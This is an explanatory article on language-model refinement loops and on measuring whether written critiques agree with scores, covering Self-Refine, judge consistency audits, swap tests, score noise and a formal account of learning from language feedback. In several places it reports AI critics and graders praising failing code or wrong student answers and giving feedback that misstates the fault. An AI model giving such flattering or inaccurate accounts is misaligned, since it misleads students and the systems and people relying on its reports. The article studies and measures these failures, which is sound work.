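# When written feedback from a language model disagrees with the score it should explain

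## Scores, written feedback and the loop that joins them

Many systems that use language models to improve text, code or prompts give each attempt a score and a written comment. The score comes from a test suite, a metric or a grading model, and the comment comes from a language model. The two should agree, but often they don't. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that finds the latest date in a list. The function compares the dates as text, so it ranks 10/01/2024 above 09/10/2025 and fails eight of its ten tests. A second model reads the code and comments, "Clear and well structured, consider adding an example." A third model, revising the function from that comment, will add an example, and the eight tests will still fail.

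The same thing happens in real classrooms. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) reports seven messages in which a language model told students in a programming course that it found no issue with their submission, although the submission was failing its tests. All seven came from the small pool of messages that students had voted Poor, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports feedback on statistics exams that opened with "Good work" when the answer was not correct. Such praise can be defended as encouragement when the reader is a student, but not when a program uses the comment to rewrite its output.

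### The parts and their names

A score is the number that a metric, test suite, reward model or grader gives an answer. A reward model is a model that has learned to score answers as people would, or according to some other standard. A critique, or written feedback, is a written comment on an answer. The critic writes the critique, and the reviser reads it and rewrites the answer. A judge is a language model that issues a verdict, such as a rating, true or false, or the better of two answers, often with a critique alongside. A single model can play all of these roles. A system may also produce several scores on the way to its result, and the target metric is the one the designer wants to raise. For the date function, it is the pass rate on the tests.

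Designers add written feedback because a score is a poor guide to repair. A score of two out of ten ranks the date function below one that scores nine, but it contains no information about dates. *Feedback Descent* (2025), which presents a method for improving texts through repeated comparison, explains that a bare preference or reward leaves out both why one output is better and how to improve it. The method therefore uses preferences to choose which candidate to keep, and accumulated comments to guide the next edit. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that training typically discards the critiques and keeps only the number, even though generative reward models already write a critique before or with their verdict.

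There is some evidence that written feedback helps, but it is mixed. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) took training questions on which a model still failed all four attempts after reinforcement learning with scalar rewards, and gave the model critiques of its answers. Step-by-step critiques led the model to correct some of its answers. So did critiques that stated only whether the answer was right or wrong, which suggests that part of the gain came from trying again after being told the first answer was wrong. *Object Aligner* (2026) compared prompt optimisation from a score alone with optimisation from the same score plus written corrections. On SciERC, a dataset for extracting information from scientific texts, the score alone brought no improvement, while adding the corrections produced a working extractor. The corrections added nothing where the format was simple and the score already located the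 error. Written feedback is therefore most useful when the score reveals little about the error, but that is also when the score is least useful for detecting a bad explanation.

### One refinement loop, step by step

A refinement loop repeats a cycle of answer, critique and revision. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from language feedback, credits Self-Refine with formalising the version in which a model criticises its own work. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model $M$ for every step and changed only the prompt $p$. The loop runs as follows, where $\|$ joins one text to the next.

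1. The model receives the task $x$ and writes a first answer, $y_0 = M(p_{gen} \| x)$.
2. The same model receives the task and the current answer and writes a critique, $fb_t = M(p_{fb} \| x \| y_t)$.
3. The program checks whether to stop, either because it has reached a fixed number of rounds or because the critique itself contains a stopping signal.
4. If the loop continues, the model receives the whole history of answers and critiques and writes the next answer, $y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$. The loop then returns to the critique.

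Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds of critique and revision. Their prompts included sample critiques that were "actionable", naming a change likely to improve the answer, and "specific", pointing to the phrase or line to change. One program added the numbers from 1 to $N$ in a loop. The critique identified the loop as the slow part and recommended the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the revised program used.

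None of these four steps uses the target metric. People, automatic metrics or another model measured the result only after the loop had ended, so the critique alone guided the revisions. This worked badly on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of them at the first attempt and 75.0% after Self-Refine, and its feedback in 94% of instances was that everything looked good. If the two figures describe the same first attempts, at least three quarters of the wrong answers received that comment. Madaan and colleagues also tried a version that used the known solutions to send only wrong answers to revision. ChatGPT then reached 76.2%, and GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing from the ordinary loop, went from 64.1% to 68.9%. Part of that improvement arose because the loop could no longer spoil correct answers. These 2023 models are weak by present standards, but the design is still in use,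 and its failures came mostly from the critique rather than the reviser.

When the loop works, the written feedback identifies the same fault that lowered the score. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) gives an example in which models write web pages and automatic checks test them. The critic found that a voting page disclosed the results too early and that votes could not be updated because the page lacked a post identifier. The reviser fixed both faults, and the two affected checks went from fail to pass.

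### Where the number comes from, and who sees it

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, distinguishes methods that use a single score to improve prompts from methods that use written critiques. Many systems use both, but they differ in where the score comes from and whether the critic sees it before writing.

In the simplest design, one judge writes both the score and the feedback. In *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), seven language models translated sentences from parliamentary records and evaluated their own and one another's translations from 0 to 100. The judge gave one translation from German, about heart disease, a 75 and wrote that two phrases had the wrong meaning. For instance, the translation had "more than any other single factor" where the German means "than all others combined". The translator then received the score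 and the comment and revised the translation once.

A judge's score and written feedback may not match. In two of the cases that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines, a model marking students' mathematics identified the key error but still awarded too many points. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) reports the reverse in a computer science course, where three models' marks tracked the teacher's fairly well, but roughly half of their comments on answers the teacher had graded 0 to 2 out of 10 contained praise. A judge can also be consistent with itself and still disagree with the target metric. When Liu and colleagues measured quality with xCOMET, a separate model that scores translations, the mean score fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after one round of revision. A judge's score and comment come from the same reading of the answer, so they can share its mistakes, and agreement between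 them is weak evidence that either is right.

In other systems, a separate metric or judge produces the score, and the critic writes without seeing it. The critic that commented on the date function, for example, read the code but never saw the test results. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) also separated the two roles. One model attempted a graduate problem, a critic commented, and a judge marked each attempt out of 100 against a reference solution, with half the marks for correctness. The solver and critic never saw the marks, although a pass ended their exchange. With a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as both solver and critic, the mean mark rose from 67.3 to 80.7. A critic can evidently help without seeing the score, but this one could see the reference solution, which it was told not to reveal.

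A critic whose prompt leaves that out has to guess what the metric rewards. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a model that reviews a customer-service agent. The reviewer is given the conversation, the company's policy and the list of available tools, but not the correct result, the criteria behind the reward, the customer's hidden circumstances or the state of the database. Even a careful critic can disagree with the metric when their judgments are based on different information or favor different qualities. For example, a critic that favors tidy code will praise it even when it fails.

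The remaining design shows the critic the score and asks for an explanation. A prompt in *Lessons Learned* (2025) states how many tests the code passed and how many it failed, then asks why in one or two sentences. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) requires the critic to begin with "Your output is wrong because". A critic prompted this way can hardly praise a failing program, but it can still blame the wrong line. It will give a reason whether or not it has found the fault, and a count of failed tests does little to help it find one.

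*GEPA* (2025), a method for improving prompts, returns the score along with text produced while computing it, such as compiler errors. This narrows the gap between score and feedback by giving the model that rewrites the prompt some record of what went wrong. But Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may misidentify the root cause of a reported error even when the tool output is accurate.

The reviser may receive both the score and the critique, whichever design produced them. In one prompt from *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives several candidate answers, each with its score and critique, and instructions to write a better answer that avoids the mistakes and keeps the strengths mentioned in the critiques. If a critique wrongly praises parts of a low-scoring answer, a reviser that follows these instructions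 will keep those parts.

### Three forms of disagreement

Feedback is contradictory when its overall judgment is the opposite of what the score indicates. Examples include commenting only "Clear and well structured" on a function that fails eight in ten of its tests, or condemning a function that passes them all. A critic can note that failing code is easy to read without contradicting the score, as long as the comment as a whole makes clear that the code fails.

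Feedback is uninformative when it would fit high-scoring and low-scoring answers equally well. "Consider adding an example", for instance, could apply to almost any function. Such a comment can look reasonable on its own, so finding it requires comparing comments across answers of different quality. Feedback can also be both contradictory and uninformative. ChatGPT's verdict that everything looked good is contradictory when attached to a wrong solution, and because it appeared in 94% of instances, it also barely helps distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

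*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses prompts for auditing judges that label an explanation inconsistent if it contradicts the judge's verdict or score, fails to justify it, or is too vague to support it. Grouping these faults makes sense when deciding whether to accept a judgment, but they are worth separating in a refinement loop. A contradictory critique can lead the reviser to keep what is broken, while an uninformative one leaves the reviser to find the fault unaided. The audit also compares the explanation with the judge's own verdict, so an explanation can pass and still conflict with an outside target metric.

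Wrong reasons are harder to catch when the verdict is correct. Suppose the critic writes that a date function is incorrect because its loop stops before the last entry. The function is incorrect, and the score reflects that, but the error is in how it compares dates. A reviser that follows this feedback will change a loop that already worked. Because the verdict matches the score, comparing the two won't reveal the critic's mistake, so someone has to check the reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns the reasoning of reward models, gives rules for extracting those reasons from an evaluation. The rules keep only specific points that the evaluation's text directly supports and discard phrases such as "needs improvement".

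### When the number is at fault

All three definitions assume the score is correct, but sometimes it is wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a reference label that gives 2 to a correct "no" in reply to a yes-or-no question, and 4 to a jumble of unrelated questions. A critic that praised the first answer and condemned the second would be right but would count as contradictory under these definitions, and training it to follow the score would make it worse.

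Scores from judges can also be unstable or too generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judge models rate each answer ten times, and found that one rating in five, often more, differed from the judge's most frequent one. Some judges gave average ratings between 7 and 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison with a better one. A critic asked to explain a 7 for such an answer will write mild praise that matches the score, so the error comes from the metric.

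Evaluators can tell a bad metric from bad feedback by checking the score against something other than the critique. This can be a fresh run of the tests, after someone has confirmed that they test the right thing, or marks from people who see neither the score nor the comment. Liu and colleagues' result needs the same caution because xCOMET is itself a learned model. They note that metrics built on language models can be systematically biased, particularly when they have no reference translation to compare with, as here. The fall of 1.33 points is good evidence that revision lowered the target metric, but somewhat weaker evidence that the translations got worse.

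## Measuring whether feedback follows the score

An evaluator who has good reason to trust the score can use it to check the critiques. The evaluator starts with a sample of answers, each with its score and critique. The sample should contain similar numbers of weak, middling and strong answers, because a critic that praises everything looks accurate on good answers. If a judge produced both the score and the critique, the evaluator also needs scores from the target metric.

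### Asking a second model whether the critique supports the verdict

The most direct procedure gives a second model, the auditor, the answer, the critique and the verdict, and asks whether the critique supports the verdict. If $a_i$ is 1 when the auditor answers yes for judgment $i$ and 0 when it answers no, the judge's consistency over $N$ judgments is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i .$$

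Checking whether the feedback matches the score catches a comment such as "Clear and well structured" attached to a verdict of fail. It misses every case where the judge misreads the answer and then explains its misreading coherently.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and had people choose the better response, or declare a tie, on five criteria, including truthfulness and overall quality. Twelve language models judged the same pairs. A natural language inference model, which decides whether one text supports or contradicts another, then determined which verdict each written rationale implied. The team compared the implied verdict with the judge's own and, separately, with the human choice. Judges sometimes reached verdicts that people disagreed with and wrote rationales that supported those verdicts. Detecting these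 cases requires the comparison with human choices, because the first comparison only checks whether a judge's rationale matches its verdict.

Any agreement rate also needs a baseline. People declared a tie in 94.6% of the safety judgments and 72.4% of the truthfulness judgments, so a rule that always gave the most common label matched them 66.0% of the time. Only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, at 68.8%. On macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, Gemini scored 49.4 and the rule scored 28.3. A judge can also score high on consistency by passing nearly every answer and writing mild praise for all of them, because nearly all of its critiques will then support its verdicts.

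### Guessing the score from the critique alone

In a stricter test, a reader, either a person or a model, guesses the score from the critique alone. The evaluator first deletes any explicit mark, such as "7/10", that the reader could copy. The evaluator also hides the answer, because a reader who could see it might judge it directly, and a correct guess would then be wrongly attributed to the critique.

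Suppose six answers produce these results.

| Answer | Score | Guess from the critique | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| F | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The reader made the same guess for an answer that scored 2 and an answer that scored 7. Of the fourteen pairs of answers with different scores, the guesses put eight in the right order and tied the other six. The correlation between scores and guesses is still about 0.82, which most people would take as a sign of good feedback.

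The slope of the line through the points shows the problem. With $s$ for the score, $g$ for the guess and bars for the averages, it is

$$b = \frac{\sum (s-\bar{s})(g-\bar{g})}{\sum (s-\bar{s})^2} = \frac{6.33}{44.83} \approx 0.14 .$$

One extra point of score moves the guess by about a seventh of a point. The correlation is this slope multiplied by the spread of the scores and divided by the spread of the guesses:

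$$r = b \cdot \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_g} \approx 0.141 \times \frac{2.73}{0.47} \approx 0.82 .$$

The guesses hardly vary, and correlation divides by their spread, so a tiny movement produces a high correlation. If the guesses rose by only a hundredth of a point for each point of score, in a perfectly straight line, the correlation would be 1.

The mean error is about 2.2 points. Guessing 7 every time without reading the critiques would give a mean error of 2.5 points, so reading all six reduced the mean error by a third of a point.

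Mean error can mislead too. Suppose a harsh critic's comments lead the reader to guess 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 7, always two points too low. The mean error is 2.0, almost the same as before, but the slope and the correlation are both 1, and adding two points to each guess recovers the score exactly. An evaluator should therefore report the slope and the mean error alongside the correlation, and plot the points. A real audit would need far more than six answers.

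A flat slope may also come from the reader, since someone who is unsure tends to guess near the middle of the scale whatever the critique contains. To check, the evaluator can have the same reader guess scores from critiques written by a knowledgeable person who knew the score. If the slope is much steeper with these critiques, the reader can do the task, and the flat slope came from the original critiques.

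Even a perfect result doesn't show that a critique's reasons are correct. A reader would still correctly guess a low score from a critique with the false claim that the date function's loop stops early.

### Praise, similarity and swapped critiques

Plotting praise against the score takes less work. The evaluator counts the comments that contain praise, or has a classifier rate each comment's tone, and compares the averages at each score level. A flat line suggests that the critic writes much the same way about every answer. Zhao and colleagues' finding about praise for weak answers comes from this kind of breakdown. But tone is only a rough guide to content. A polite critic may open every comment with a compliment and then identify the fault exactly, and a blunt critic may condemn an answer that deserves it but blame the wrong line. The plot is therefore best used to choose which comments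 to read.

Comparing a model's critique with a human one by textual similarity works less well, because two comments on the same answer share a subject even if they reach different conclusions. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) used cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in a numerical representation of their meaning. When the model and the human rater gave the same score, the mean similarity of their rationales was 0.597 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.460 for GPT-3.5. When their scores differed by a point, the similarities were generally higher.

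In a swap test, the evaluator pairs an answer with a critique written for a different answer and checks whether a judge notices the mismatch. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with school essays in *Beyond Score Prediction*. They started with 50 pieces of feedback that they had edited and experts had validated, then paired each essay with feedback on another essay that came from the same assignment and had a neighbouring score. This gave 88 mismatched pairs. GPT-5.5 checked the feedback against 166 yes-or-no criteria. True feedback averaged 0.969 and swapped feedback 0.379, and the true feedback scored higher in all 88 comparisons.

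BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, scored the true feedback higher in only 40 of 78 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It compared the feedback with the scoring guide's description of an essay at that level and did not use the essay itself.

The perfect result is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Jin and colleagues refined their criteria on the same true feedback that they later used in the test. A second trial is more convincing, though it relied on only one expert. The expert chose between two pieces of feedback of similar quality on each of 43 essays, and the criteria matched the expert's choice on 40.

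The swaps may have been easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the score. The largest fall was on criteria about evidence, from 0.939 to 0.108, and feedback that cites a different student's examples is easy to spot even if both essays deserve the same score. Passing a swap test therefore shows that feedback matches its answer, but not that it follows the score. A harder test would swap critiques between two attempts that share most of their text but differ in score, such as the date function before and after someone repairs the comparison. Feedback like "Clear and well structured" would fail this test because it fits both attempts equally well.

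### Allowing for noise in the score

Noise in the score affects all these measurements. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores for single answers with the same judges' choices between pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the two conflicted in 23.32% of cases. In some of these, the judge preferred the answer with the lower score. In others, only one of the two methods produced a tie, such as when two answers both scored 4 but the judge preferred one of them.

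Coarse scales are part of the cause, since a five-point scale gives answers of different quality the same score. Wang and colleagues asked for a score out of 100 and averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of using the one it printed, and conflicts fell to 14.89%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found a similar problem between models, where Llama 70B, using a five-point scale, gave the answer that GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher rating only 50.1% of the time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, averaging two ratings per answer didn't remove the conflict with head-to-head choices, although stronger models such as GPT-5-Chat were more consistent.

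If the score comes from a judge, the evaluator should score some of the answers several times, because a critic's feedback can't be expected to match the score more closely than repeated scores of the same answer agree with each other.

### True or false, ratings, and which comes first

The way a system asks for a judgment affects how well the critique and verdict fit together. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, tested this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with its own list of criteria, and each criterion $k$ had a weight $w_k$. A judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and a formula turned the decisions into a reward:

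$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)},$$

where $z_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when that verdict is true and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets two criteria weighted 5 and 2 but fails a third weighted 3 earns 7/10. Negative weights mark undesirable behaviour, so a verdict of true on one of those lowers the reward.

Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote answers in two subjects. Either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B judged them, making eight combinations of answering model, judge and subject. In the standard arrangement, the judge considered one criterion at a time and wrote a critique followed by true or false. The researchers then changed one feature of this arrangement at a time.

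Measuring accuracy required correct verdicts, or gold labels. GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judged the same material, and their majority verdict became the gold label. For ratings from 0 to 10, the gold value was the average of the three models' ratings. GPT-OSS-120B also audited consistency, using the answer, criterion, critique and verdict.

True/false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques than ratings were in seven of the eight settings. Ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B but raised it in three of four with the smaller judge. Ratings looked more stable, both when the judge repeated a judgment and when the researchers made its instructions stricter or more lenient. Part of that advantage arises because a change from true to false counts as a complete disagreement, while a change from 6 to 7 counts as a tenth of one.

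The comparison of consistency has a similar weakness, because the auditor used different instructions for the two formats. The critique had to support every required part of the criterion for a true verdict, and identify at least one missing or wrong part for a false one. For a rating, the auditor checked whether the number was a reasonable summary of the critique and allowed small variations. The seven-to-one result may therefore reflect the difference in instructions as well as the difference in format.

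Consistency was also higher in seven of the eight settings when the judge gave its verdict before the critique rather than after it. The auditor's task was the same for both orders, so this comparison is cleaner. Giving the verdict first was also the most accurate arrangement in five settings, though it made judges more lenient. They recognised more of the criteria that answers met but caught fewer of those that answers failed. The researchers suggest that a weaker judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict.

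Much of the gain in consistency may arise simply because a judge that has already answered "false" only has to write something that supports "false". This consistency can help in a refinement loop, but it also means the critique will agree with the verdict even when the verdict is wrong.

Writing the feedback first doesn't guarantee that the score depends on it, either. Jin and colleagues trained an essay-scoring model to write feedback and then a score, but rewarded only the score. The model's agreement with human marks rose from 0.334 to 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the quality of its feedback, measured on the 166 criteria, fell from 0.698 to 0.561. A version they trained to give the score without feedback also reached 0.804.

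Judging all the criteria in a single call saved money but lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings. It also made the smaller judge much less consistent and more likely to return "true", especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. The effect on GPT-OSS-20B's consistency was mixed.

#### Better judgments and better training

The study then used the judges to train the answering models, and better judgments did not always produce a better model. Ratings, which had less consistent critiques, gave the higher test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. The overall result is weak, because ratings would win 10 or more of 16 coin tosses about 23% of the time. The result for GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger judge, is more persuasive, although its eight comparisons aren't independent.

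The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Such effects can be large. In the appendix, when the smaller judge assessed science answers from Qwen3-1.7B, judging all criteria together raised the share of tied pairs from 26.3% to 63.6% and the share of groups with no differences from 2.6% to 33.8%.

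The model was trained only on the rewards, not the critiques, so a critique that contradicted its verdict could do no direct harm. The finding shows that consistency between critique and verdict is a poor predictor of how useful a judge's scores are. It leaves open how much consistency matters for a reviser that reads the critiques.

Verdict-first judging led in 12 of 16 comparisons among the three arrangements of critique and verdict. The appendix repeats the training with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as both judge and answering model:

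| Judge's output | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, critique first, one criterion at a time | 0.314 | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.577 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.318 | 0.523 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
| True/false, verdict first | 0.318 | 0.498 | 0.584 | 0.578 |
| True/false, no critique | 0.310 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.576 |
| True/false, all criteria in one call | 0.320 | 0.513 | 0.582 | 0.574 |

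Verdict-first judging beats the standard arrangement on three of the four tests, but by at most 0.009, and loses the fourth by 0.035, so its average is slightly lower. Ratings also beat the standard arrangement on three of the four tests, and their average is higher. Each figure is the best from several checkpoints and has no estimate of variation between runs, so the small differences deserve little weight.

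A separate experiment passed written feedback to a reviser. A judge that could see the criteria chose one to three general hints, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. A second model call, which could not see the criteria, turned those hints into specific feedback. One revision then raised the mean score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every comparison. The experiment did not measure whether the feedback agreed with the scores, so it can't show how much of the difference came from agreement.

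### How far to trust the auditor

In that study, GPT-OSS-120B audited the critiques, supplied one of the three votes for each gold label and graded the trained models. It also comes from the same family as one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B. The paper does not report comparing GPT-OSS-120B's audits with human judgments. If it tends to accept vague explanations, or makes some of the same medical errors as GPT-OSS-20B, the audits, gold labels and grades could all be biased in the same direction.

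Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines answers about Indian financial regulation, used phi4-mini to recheck judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Either model could be wrong when they disagreed, so people adjudicated as well. The original audit had looked only at answers that a strict scoring rule had marked wrong, so it could find answers the rule had wrongly failed but not those it had wrongly passed. An audit of critiques is limited in the same way if it samples only low scores or only user complaints.

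Evidence on whether auditor models agree with people is mixed. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages extracted from human rights cases were enough to support the outcome. The better models reached only fair agreement with a legal expert (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and this estimate is uncertain because it comes from 30 documents. The models also disagreed with one another on the same document, while the expert's judgments stayed stable.

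*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a much better match. People scored the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events without seeing the model judge's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, over 94% of their ratings fell within one point of the judge's, and the average difference was less than half a point. This is encouraging, but "within one point" is a generous standard, since a judge that gave every forecast a 3 would meet it for every human rating from 2 to 4. The legal task also required expertise that a general judge may lack, and so do many tasks for which people build refinement loops.

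Auditing is harder when the auditor must match a free-text complaint to a known fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared two matching rules. The strict rule gave credit when the judge quoted text that overlapped the faulty passage, and the generous rule used a small language model to decide whether the complaint identified the passage. On RAGTruth, a dataset with unsupported passages marked, the two rules agreed on 94% of passages when the judge had seen the relevant facts but only 70% when it hadn't, so the result depended more on the choice of rule when the judge lacked those facts. A second family of models reproduced the small model's decisions on this dataset, but no person checked them.

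Some failures come from the code that counts the verdicts rather than from the judgments themselves. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, found it inside INCORRECT, and counted every wrong answer as correct. The first run therefore reported 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, although the researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts. Before trusting an auditor, the evaluator should look for counts that can't be right, such as zero inconsistent critiques from a weak judge.

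The auditor's error rate is measurable. The evaluator can take judgments that people have found consistent, reverse the verdicts and see how many of the spoiled pairs the auditor still accepts. A sample of natural judgments that people have labelled without seeing the auditor's decisions is better still, because real inconsistencies are usually subtler than reversed verdicts. If the auditor accepts a share $p$ of consistent pairs and a share $q$ of inconsistent ones, and $c$ is the true consistency, the rate it reports will be

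$$\text{reported} = pc + q(1-c), \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{\text{reported} - q}{p - q}.$$

Suppose that two judging formats are both 80% consistent and the auditor accepts 95% of the good pairs in each. If the auditor's instructions lead it to accept 40% of the bad pairs in one format and 20% in the other, it will report consistency of 84% and 80%. The four-point gap would come entirely from the auditor. Comparing true/false verdicts with ratings therefore requires separate values of $p$ and $q$ for each format.

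### What learning from feedback requires

These procedures detect disagreement but don't show when it prevents a system from improving. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when it does. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action $a$ and receives written feedback $o$, but never sees the reward $r(a)$. In a refinement loop, the action is an answer and the reward is its score. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best action.

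The agent considers hypotheses about the task, where each hypothesis $\eta$ is a description that determines the reward and feedback each action would receive. For the date function, one hypothesis might be that the tests require the program to compare real dates, and another that comparing the dates as text is enough. The agent must be able to work out the rewards each hypothesis implies.

It also needs a *hypothesis verifier*, which measures how much feedback conflicts with a hypothesis. The verifier returns a loss $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ of 0 if the two are compatible and up to 1 if they conflict. Computing this loss doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is true. For example, the feedback "This will sort some dates wrongly" conflicts with the hypothesis that text comparison is good enough, so the agent can discard that hypothesis without seeing any test results.

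#### Unbiased and informative feedback

The central assumption is that feedback is *unbiased*: for every action, the true hypothesis must fit the feedback at least as well, on average, as any other. In symbols, if feedback $O$ comes from the distribution $f_\eta(a)$ that hypothesis $\eta$ implies, then

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a, O, \eta')\big].$$

This allows occasional mistakes. Suppose a critic comments on the faulty date function many times, wrongly praising it 30% of the time and condemning it otherwise. Praise contradicts the true hypothesis and condemnation contradicts the false one, so the true hypothesis has an average loss of 0.3, the false one has 0.7, and the true one still fits the feedback better. If the critic praises the function 60% of the time, the losses are 0.6 and 0.4, and more feedback makes the agent more confident in the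 false hypothesis.

Systematically contradictory feedback breaks this assumption. The assumption applies to each action separately, so accurate comments on other answers can't make up for a critic that regularly and wrongly praises this one. It also depends on how the verifier interprets the text. A critic that always reversed its verdicts would still be useful to a verifier that corrected for the reversal.

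Uninformative feedback leaves the assumption intact. "Consider adding an example" is compatible with both hypotheses, so each has a loss of 0 and the truth ties for the best fit. What it breaks is a second condition, that the feedback is informative about the reward, which Xu and colleagues call *discriminative*. There must be some fixed number $C_F$ for which

$$|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F \, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a, o, \eta') - \ell_\eta^{\min}(a)\big],$$

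where $\ell_\eta^{\min}(a)$ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves. In words, if a false hypothesis predicts a different reward, the feedback must fit it noticeably worse than the best-fitting one. Suppose the date function's true reward is 0.2 and the false hypothesis predicts 1. The left side is then 0.64. With the critic that praises it 30% of the time, the difference in losses is 0.4, and a $C_F$ of 1.6 is enough for this action. With "Consider adding an example" the difference is 0, and no value of $C_F$ will do.

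A model can still learn from feedback that doesn't follow the score. For example, a critic might call every answer excellent and then supply the correct code. Nobody could infer the score from that comment, but a reviser that copies the code will succeed on the next attempt.

When feedback gives a correct verdict with wrong reasons, its effect on learning depends on which parts the verifier uses. If the verifier uses only the verdict, "this function fails" counts against the false hypothesis and learning can proceed. If it also uses the false claim that the loop stops early, it may reject the true hypothesis, under which the loop is fine. A critic that regularly makes such claims breaks the assumption of unbiased feedback. An agent could avoid this by ignoring the reasons, but it would then learn no more than it could from the score.

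#### How much faster the right words can be

Xu and colleagues measure the value of feedback with the *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could still surprise the agent. An action could surprise the agent if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions almost equally well but predict clearly different rewards for this one. A small value means that feedback on a few answers settles the rewards of the rest, and the value is infinite if the feedback is random text.

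The main example is a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ possible choices at each step, where the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column gives the size for five steps with ten choices each, leaving out constant factors.

| Feedback | Transfer eluder dimension | Five steps, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $O(\lvert S\rvert^L)$ | 100,000 |
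| Position of the first mistake | $O(\lvert S\rvert L)$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | $O(L)$ | 5 |
| The full solution | $O(1)$ | 1 |

Locating the first mistake removes most of the search, so a comment that names the wrong line does much more harm than a vague one. Xu and colleagues also prove that discriminative feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward alone, if the verifier interprets it properly.

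HELiX keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic of them. When one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action. Over $T$ rounds, its regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, apart from terms that depend on the number of distinct hypotheses, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the verifier is wrong by up to $\Delta$ on average, each round adds an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$ to the regret bound, so more attempts don't remove the effect of a persistent bias.

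Ordinary refinement loops don't have this guarantee. They usually give a model the history and ask for the next answer, which resembles choosing one plausible hypothesis and acting on it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this method has no general bound on regret. In their experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper, a prompt-based version of HELiX did better than asking for one line of reasoning and one move. They also point out that nobody can estimate the transfer eluder dimension directly for a language model.

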